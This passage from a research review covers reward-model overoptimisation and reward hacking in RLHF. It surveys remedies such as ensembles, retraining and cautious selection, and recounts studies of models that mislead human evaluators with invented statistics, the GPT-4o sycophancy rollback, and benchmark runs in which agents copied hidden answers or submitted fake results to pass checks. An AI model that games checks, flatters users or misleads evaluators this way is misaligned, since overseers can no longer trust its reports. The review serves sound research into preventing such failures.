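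Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six reward models, with a gold model supplying the true reward. Five of the six were trained on the gold model's labels. They ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly and had reward variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The sixth was the gold model with its scores squeezed together, which kept its accuracy at 100% but cut its variance to 0.11. Training against it raised the gold score much more slowly than training against less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy that included accuracy on other models' outputs.

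The figure is negative in large part because of the sixth model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so it is no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. In another experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and there was no matching rise in the gold score. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy.

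These results make overoptimisation experiments harder to interpret, because a run that shows no decline after a fixed number of steps may have a sound reward model, or one whose scores are so close together that the policy has barely moved. In the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned proxies raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner than those from the gold score and could reverse.

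### Flat maxima and accurate scores

A flat landscape at the start of training is a nuisance, but a flat maximum at the end may be a good sign. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often means climbing a narrow spike in the proxy. Their remedy is to penalise steepness during training:

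objective = average proxy reward − γ · (length of its gradient)²

The argument is that the penalty steers training towards maxima where small changes to the policy's parameters barely change the reward. Under some assumptions, small changes to the output then barely change the reward either. If the true reward varies smoothly, a proxy that scores two nearly identical outputs very differently must be wrong about at least one of them.

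The last step has a formula. Suppose that the policy writes pairs of similar outputs whose proxy scores differ by more than K with probability P, while their true rewards differ by at most D, which is smaller than K. Then the proxy's average penalty under the Bradley–Terry formula exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With K = 3 and D = 0.5, the proxy is at least 95% sure of a preference that people would hold at most 62% of the time. If a tenth of pairs are like this, the excess is at least 0.02.

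Ackermann and colleagues compared their penalty with the usual KL penalty and with no penalty. The first three rows of the table give win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, for policies trained with a reward model. The last two rows give accuracy on GSM8K for policies trained against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer.

| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
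|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty performed best in every comparison. In the mathematics runs with the smaller policy and no penalty, the gradient grew just as accuracy began to fall, and the policy started filling its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. In a separate experiment on Reddit summaries, the reward model's error on the policy's current outputs rose and fell with the gradient. The researchers chose each penalty's strength by trying several values. GPT-4.1 Nano both judged the win rates and supplied the preferences used to train the reward models, so faults in its judgements would not show up in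 the win rates.

The theory is weaker than the results. It assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text is discrete, and it offers no protection against a maximum that is broad but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and say they know of no proxy reward with such a maximum. However, Tiwari and colleagues reported wide peaks around their optimised strings, and a reward that favours length tends to rise gradually rather than peak sharply. A small gradient can also be misleading, because a policy that answers every problem with the same high-scoring sentence has no reward variance and therefore zero gradient, however bad the sentence is.

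The last row of the table is the clearest case here of a stronger policy doing worse against a flawed judge. Without a penalty, the larger policy fell far below its starting accuracy and ended below the smaller one. Wang's larger policy was also a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, facing a Qwen judge of the same size on the same problems, but its accuracy fell only from 61% to 43%, even though the judge did not have the right answer. Wang's policy had first been trained on 2,000 worked solutions, and its reward came from a yes-or-no question instead of a written mark from 1 to 5. Either difference might explain why it kept writing plausible mathematics while the other policy drifted into stray brackets, but no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

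## Experiments on making bad optima rarer or harder to reach

Attempts to repair reward models also provide evidence about how many bad optima they have. If a simple change stops the failures, there were probably only a few kinds, or they depended on something superficial. If new ones soon appear under further optimisation, there were many. More comparisons and larger reward models delay the fall in true reward, and penalties on the gradient or on χ² divergence can make the fall smaller. Other remedies are meant to correct the reward model's errors, or to select outputs so that the errors matter less.

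### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023 two groups tested ensembles, in which several reward models score the same output. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed, which sets the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the data. An error that appears in only one copy therefore comes from the random seed.

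They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one copy gives a worthless summary a score of 10 and the other four give it 0. The mean is 2 and the minimum is 0. The variance is 16, so the third rule gives −6 if the multiple is 0.5. Fooling a single copy therefore raises the combined score under the mean but not under the other two rules.

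The set-up followed that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in the main runs, 44-million-parameter proxies. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined with the minimum and variance rules, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy.

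Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and variance rules reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With noisy labels, a penalty strength of 0.01 was enough for these rules, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. Adding a fourth copy of the reward model helped noticeably, but a fifth made little further difference.

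Taken alone, these results suggest that many bad optima are accidents, since a different random seed is enough to expose them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and turned each into five reward models. Two reward models can have different zero points for the same prompt, which makes the minimum or median of their scores meaningless, so the researchers added a small training penalty that kept the scores for each pair of responses centred near zero.

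The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest models for scoring summaries, for example, averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time. Reward models also gave higher scores to another model's top output if the two models shared a pretraining run, so some of their errors must come from pretraining.

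Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did best. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the win rate against the base policy was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. In reinforcement learning, the policy's score from a larger reward model fell least often with these separately pretrained ensembles. However, the larger model had been trained on the same comparisons, and evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not, found more reward hacking.

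Eisenstein and colleagues then found five behaviours that even the diverse ensembles did not prevent. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases near the training data, but far from that data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

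Shared errors can matter even when they are a small part of each scorer's errors. Suppose that each of five scorers overrates 10% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only one bad output in 100,000. But if a tenth of each scorer's errors are common to all five, they all overrate at least 1% of bad outputs. Compared with using a single scorer, best-of-n then needs about ten times as many samples to find an overrated bad output equally often, which adds about 2.3 nats of KL divergence.

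Disagreement between reward models is also a poor warning sign early in optimisation. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and a gold model's scores. It was −0.05 on the base policy's answers and −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to find failures. Penalising disagreement may therefore add mostly noise until the policy produces answers unlike the reward models' training data.

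Later work has made ensembles more efficient. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared model and reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. Separate models that start from the same pretrained network share many errors anyway, so sharing the network may lose little. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other variants, such as giving each member a small set of extra weights, averaging several models' weights into one, and combining specialised sub-networks. Members that share one base model are still likely to share its biases.

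### Retraining on the optimised policy's outputs

If a reward model fails on outputs unlike its training data, developers can label those outputs and train it again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran this cycle four times. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps.

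In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the base policy. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the base policy kept positive scores even at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most variants gained little after the third. Slight overoptimisation remained in every variant after the fourth round.

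Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Pooling gives later reward models more data, which itself helps. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so it matters which outputs the comparisons cover as well as how many there are. Gao and colleagues' proxies did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the first reward model was probably very weak, and some of the improvement may not carry over to one that starts with plenty of data.

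A badly overoptimised policy was hard to improve, even with a better reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had left little variety in the policy's outputs, so there were few better ones to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the old policy's weights and those of its earlier starting point helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

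The gold model's labels are correct by definition here, so each round can fix whatever errors the policy has exploited. Human labellers, however, may be misled by the same outputs as the reward model. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that when policies and judges adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Fresh labels are also slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, which updates the reward model throughout training without new labels. R2M feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model along with the text. After each policy update, it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt as preferred and rejected. It then adjusts only the small part of the reward model that reads the activations and produces the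 score.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in that run. With a smaller policy, R2M raised the win rate for Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. R2M also encouraged larger policy changes, so the gains did not come from optimising less.

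These gains are surprising, because the new training pairs come only from the reward model's own rankings. If it ranks a padded answer first, the update should reinforce that mistake. A variant that updated only the scoring layer, without using the activations, shows the risk. It raised the win rate on instructions slightly, to 31.8%, but lowered the win rate on summaries to 66.9%. The activations seem to help, since replacing them with random noise cut R2M's win rate on instructions to 26.4%. But all these figures compare finished policies, so they don't show whether longer training would have led to a decline.

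### Training a reward model on its own failures

Bukharin and colleagues' searching policy looks for the reward model's errors deliberately, whereas retraining in rounds corrects those a policy happens to find. The researchers kept its answers as training data when the disagreement between the target and the second reward model was more than 1.96 standard deviations above its normal level. They paired each one, as the rejected answer, with an ordinary answer that had scored above average. This required no human labels, because an answer that passes the filter is very likely to be bad.

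They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and ran the search against it again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. In the experiment with real preference data, policies trained against the resulting reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In the gold-model experiment, the best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that scores began to fall later. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so ordinary accuracy gave little sign of the errors that had cut training short.

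A search that had found failures for almost every prompt stopped finding them after about 2,000 extra training pairs. This suggests that it had been finding the same few kinds of failure. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect a lack of variety, because adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse.

The reward model may still have bad optima even though the search was blocked. The search relies on two reward models giving different scores, so it misses any error they share, such as overrating lists or long summaries. The procedure also uses about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. A simpler method, which uses answers to unrelated prompts as extra rejected examples, was a strong alternative, although training with it was less stable.

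### Accuracy among the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which of a reward model's errors do the most damage. They assume that the base policy's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model may put quality levels in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the usual weights of e^(score/β) for a KL penalty of strength β, this gives

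average true reward = ∫ t(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and t(u) is the true reward of outputs that score u. The KL divergence depends only on β, whatever mistakes the reward model makes. When β is small, low-scoring outputs get very little weight, so mistakes about them have little effect.

If a reward model ranks the worst tenth of outputs in reverse order, the average true reward at β = 0.1 (a KL divergence of 1.3 nats) is less than 0.0001 below the 0.90 achieved with a perfect scorer. If it reverses the best tenth instead, the average is 0.89. With stronger optimisation, this second average peaks at about 0.925 at 2.3 nats and then falls towards 0.9, while the average with a perfect scorer would approach 1.

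The model therefore produces only the mildest kind of overoptimisation. The final policy is still much better than the base policy's average of 0.5, and the reward model would have to reverse the entire top half to erase the gain. This is because outputs of equal quality always get equal scores in the model, so a worthless summary cannot happen to score at the top.

Very good training examples are hard to get because the base policy seldom writes them. Answers from a stronger system are easy to collect, but an ordinary reward model may learn that system's style instead of what makes the answers good. In one test, 5,000 such answers did not help. Zhang and colleagues instead used rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 drafted each rubric, then compared two strong answers and added criteria that separated them. For one medical question, it added a criterion requiring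 the answer to call for urgent imaging. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the policy's answers against the criteria.

The first rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on 40.3% of pairs of stronger answers, counting ties as mistakes. Revising them with four pairs of excellent answers raised agreement to 49.2%. Agreement on pairs of weaker answers rose less, from 66.2% to 68.9%. On medical questions, policies trained with the first rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model. Policies trained with the revised rubrics won 31.4%, or 34.4% when the excellent answers came from a wider range of systems. In longer runs, performance peaked early and fell rapidly with the first rubrics, while the rubrics based on varied excellent answers delayed the decline until late in training.

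GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could hide faults that it shares with the rubrics. But scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria curated by experts, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. The more varied examples led to better policies even though accuracy among the better answers was slightly lower, at 47.9%, so that accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains.

### Selecting outputs more cautiously

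Developers can also keep a flawed reward model and change how they use it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward on the base policy's outputs. How much harm a given error can do depends on how well the base policy covers good answers. For a good policy π* that the developers would like to match, they define

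C = average of π*(y) / π₀(y) over outputs y drawn from π*

C is the χ² divergence plus 1. If π* chooses evenly among the best 1% of the base policy's outputs, C is 100. A higher C means poorer coverage.

They prove that, in the worst case, any method of selecting outputs falls short of π* by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

This is because ε² is an average. If all the error falls on a fraction 1/C of the base policy's outputs, its typical size there can be √C times ε, and π* may favour those outputs.

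Suppose that the base policy in best-of-n sampling answers a mathematics question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward model scores these answers just below 1. Another 0.25% of the policy's answers are wrong but score 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. The reward model's average squared error is then about 0.0025. Best-of-n succeeds if it draws at least one right answer and no wrong answer that scores 1. The chance of success peaks at 89% with about 36 samples and falls to 8% by 1,000 samples. If the base policy is right only 0.1% of the time, the chance peaks at 12%, with about 336 samples. The reward model is about as accurate as before, but finding a right answer now takes so many samples that they usually include a wrong answer that scores 1.

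Huang, Block and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-n that uses rejection sampling, which draws outputs and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. The method is designed to imitate a χ² penalty, which multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. When scores are bounded, this factor has a fixed maximum, whereas under best-of-n the maximum is n and rises with every extra sample.

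In the example, this method would choose between right and overrated answers roughly in proportion to how often the base policy writes them. If 10% of the policy's answers were right, the method would be right about 98% of the time, however many more samples it drew. If only 0.1% were right, overrated answers would outnumber right ones, and more samples could not raise the method's accuracy above about 29%.

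Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen penalty strength, their method achieves the best guarantee possible in their framework. They also prove that, for any fixed strength, extra samples do no further harm beyond a certain point. On GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy under their method levelled off. Both methods used the same reward model, so the decline depended on the selection rule as well as on the reward model's errors. Developers still have to choose the penalty strength, usually without knowing ε or C.

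The experiments used different measures of success, so the sizes of the effects below are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Five reward models, gold-model labels | Best-of-n gold score up to 30% higher, or 75% with noisy labels | Overoptimisation in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty |
| Five separately pretrained reward models, human labels | Summary win rate of 90%, up from 85.3% | Lists, long summaries, copying and missing numbers |
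| Four rounds of retraining | No collapse beyond 200 nats | A small amount of overoptimisation, with little gain after round three |
| R2M | Win rate of 38.2% on instructions, up from 30.2% | No outside check on the reward model's confident mistakes |
| Adversarial training | Two to three times as many stable training steps | Errors that both reward models share |
| Rubrics revised with varied excellent answers | Medical win rate of 34.4%, up from 21.7% | A decline late in training |
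| Cautious selection | No continuing decline as n grows | A loss that depends on the scorer's error and the base policy's coverage |

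## Training runs judged by people and reports from deployed systems

Experiments that use a model as the final judge miss any fault the judge shares with the reward model. Some researchers have therefore asked people to judge the optimised outputs, and a few developers have described what went wrong in systems they were building for the public.

### Summaries that people came to like less

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of their summary scorer, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the scorer predicted, and the gap widened. Eventually, higher scores went with a lower chance of being preferred. The most heavily optimised policy was about 250 nats from the base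 policy, far further than best-of-n can reach.

Labellers preferred summaries from one of the project's main policies, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model about ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, 43% of the time. The scorers were still useful on pairs of summaries from the optimised policies, where they agreed with labellers 62% of the time. The method therefore produced good or bad summaries depending on how strongly the researchers optimised the policies.

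The learned scorer also withstood more optimisation than ROUGE, a simple, standard measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When the researchers used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, human-judged quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than it did with the learned scorers.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a failure in which people's ratings rise but the work gets no better. Unlike a fall in ratings, this failure doesn't warn developers that something is wrong.

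The two tasks had known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for its problem, an average of 34.

The reading task had two versions, one with a scorer trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other with a scorer trained on choices made on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human evaluations to train a scorer for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

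35 people judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from before or after PPO training. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
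|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer trained on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, scorer trained on chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. Low effort does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

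The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on running tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily find its mistake.

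### Errors in the judgements themselves

A better reward model would not necessarily have prevented this. If H is the rating that an evaluator would give an output, the scorer's error has two parts:

U − V = (U − H) + (H − V)

The error in a learned scorer has two parts. The first is the scorer's failure to predict people's ratings, which more data and larger models can reduce. The second is the difference between those ratings and the true reward, which remains even if the scorer predicts the ratings perfectly. Experiments with a gold reward model measure only the first part.

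In the programming task, the crude two-test reward predicted evaluators' ratings better than actual correctness did. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, while the correlation for correctness was only 0.49. More ratings of the same kind would therefore have taught a scorer to reward the same mistakes.

The time limit probably explains much of the gap in the reading task. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the evaluators had only three minutes. Professional labellers may get longer or have better tools, so these error rates don't carry over to other RLHF projects.

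### A dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the experiment's code and found that the training software had cut the passages to a small fraction of their length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The scorers received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage.

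The model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the scorer had no way to recognise it, so training could reward almost nothing except more persuasive arguments. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the version with the chatbot-comparison scorer, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the score rose. When they used the newer model with the original restrictions on the text, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell during training. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, though the original decline also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

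Wen's group defends the design in a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages. They withheld the passage from the scorer to imitate real supervision, in which people don't have time to check a long source. The critics answer that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as standard practice.

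Both sides have a point, but the critique greatly weakens the result as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Training on approval produced persuasive errors when the model could not raise its score by answering correctly, but the model learned to answer correctly once that raised its score. It is unclear how often real projects resemble the first case, though some probably do when labellers can barely check the answers.

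The critique does not refute all of the original study. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the version with the other scorer. The software had also cut about a third of the programming problems short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That result is now the study's strongest evidence that training for approval can mislead people, although its reward came from two fixed tests rather than a learned scorer.

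### Images that get worse as their scores rise

In image generation, the damage is often easy to see. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator for 400 steps to raise its score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. They also tracked three other learned scorers that were not used in training. The second column of the table shows how often each scorer picks the image that people prefer, and the last two show how its average score changed.

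| Scorer | Accuracy on people's choices | Change by step 200 | Change by step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the training reward) | 60.3% | +3.4% | +7.3% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.1% | −2.8% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.3% | +6.2% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −4.4% |

For the first 200 steps, the CLIP score rose with almost no loss in HPS or HP, the two scores meant to capture human preference. After that, HPS and HP both fell, while ICT, which like CLIP responds to the match between image and text, kept rising. ICT and HP predict people's choices about equally well on ordinary pairs of images, but here they moved in opposite directions. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore not enough to decide which score to trust once training has changed the images.

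*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes such images as having little variety, repeated structures and exaggerated local details. People can spot these faults at a glance, but they have to check a statistic to find out that it was invented.

According to Ba and colleagues, the first signs of collapse are slight, but once the collapse is obvious, the run is hard to rescue. In their method, a vision-language model checks for early signs, removes the scorer responsible and returns the run to an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the resulting images in nearly 80% of comparisons.

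People can recognise the failure in this case, but the case is weak evidence of how common such failures are. CLIP was trained on images and captions instead of people's preferences, and it was the least accurate of the four scorers. The researchers chose it to show how scorers can conflict. The fall in the table was measured with other models' scores instead of people's ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

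The best-documented failure in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

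OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users can't rate each answer as training produces it, so the signal presumably came from a model that predicted their ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

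A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favour it even though neither signal has changed.

The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

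OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

This case is stronger than most laboratory results in one respect, because nobody set out to overoptimise and the outcome was still worse than the previous version by the developer's own standard. As in the study of persuasive answers, the error lay at least partly in people's judgements. Users gave a thumbs-up to answers that agreed with them, and the trial measured success partly by the same kind of approval, so it was unlikely to expose the fault.

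OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that several changes may have contributed, including fresher data and the way the model used its memory of past conversations. It did not report a run that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the shift came from that signal.

### Why DeepSeek limited its learned rewards

Other evidence comes from developers who avoided learned rewards because they expected them to fail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models trained to reason. The first, R1-Zero, was trained on mathematics, programming and logic with rewards set entirely by rules, such as whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs. Retraining the reward model during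 training would also have taken more compute and complicated the process.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The KL penalty was weak, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point.

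The second model, R1, also had to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, which no rule can check. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its DeepSeek-V3 model, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It took some precautions with the helpfulness data. It had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.

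Even so, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the example of a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

The helpfulness reward model in that example had learned from questions that didn't call for reasoning, so one possible explanation is that the run sacrificed a skill the reward didn't measure. This would resemble the theorem about neglected features. The example doesn't show that people would have disliked the high-scoring answers to ordinary questions, because the comparison is with programming results, not people's ratings.

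DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes its reasons, which are that a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, and that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". One company's experience is limited evidence for "inevitably", but the claim fits the experiments in which policies earned perfect step scores with empty or trivial answers.

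These choices show that a leading developer took the danger seriously enough to let it shape training, but still found learned rewards worth using in small amounts. They don't show how many steps would have been safe, because a developer that expects trouble at some unknown point has good reason to stop well before it.

### Cheating on tests is a different problem

Developers now often address reward hacking explicitly. Anthropic (2026), for example, lists it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as part of a broad alignment assessment that also covers sabotage and awareness of being tested. But many recent reports of reward hacking concern AI agents that tamper with tests, timers or scoring code, which can happen without any error in a learned reward function.

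In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured reward hacking in 13 models. Each model had access to a command line and files, and worked through tasks such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a hidden file that already contained the answers and copied them. In another, R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and saw that the script required only three numbers and a model file, so it submitted plausible invented numbers and an empty file.

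By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the set-up in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The two models share an architecture and pretraining, so the difference must come from their later training. Thaman describes V3's later training as mainly imitation of examples and R1-Zero's as pure reinforcement learning.

The large gap between the models is more believable than the exact rates. The benchmark's reported rates for V3 are as low as 0.4% within a single family of tasks. A rate that low would require at least 250 scored attempts, which is hard to reconcile with a design of ten instances per family and six steps per instance.

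Neither rate is direct evidence about learned reward functions. R1-Zero's training used only rule-based rewards. V3's training probably included some learned rewards, since DeepSeek based R1's preference data on V3's pipeline, yet V3 had the lower rate. The benchmark also counts exploits whether or not the final answer is right. The o3 run that copied its answers passed the correctness check, so it would not count as a bad optimum if the true reward were correctness alone.

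The rate also depends heavily on the environment. Simple precautions, such as hiding files and checking each step, cut the average rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%. Harder versions of the tasks raised R1-Zero's rate to 22.3%. The benchmark does not estimate what share of a learned scorer's high-scoring outputs are bad.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also lists exploitation of learned rewards, exploitation of tests and manipulation of the computing environment as distinct mechanisms that researchers should not combine into one rate.

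### Which runs become public

Published cases are a poor sample of training runs, and may make failures look more or less common than they are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs end in a clear failure. If researchers write up half of the failures but only 1% of the uneventful runs, about half of the published cases are failures, although only 2% of the runs failed. If companies instead announce every success and admit to one failure in ten, only 0.2% of the published cases are failures. Academic papers on reward hacking probably overrepresent failures, while product announcements probably underrepresent them.

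The GPT-4o account comes closest to giving the total needed to calculate a failure rate. In the year before the post-mortem, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. One withdrawal among so few updates is not enough to estimate a rate, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in place, so milder cases in other updates could have gone unnoticed.

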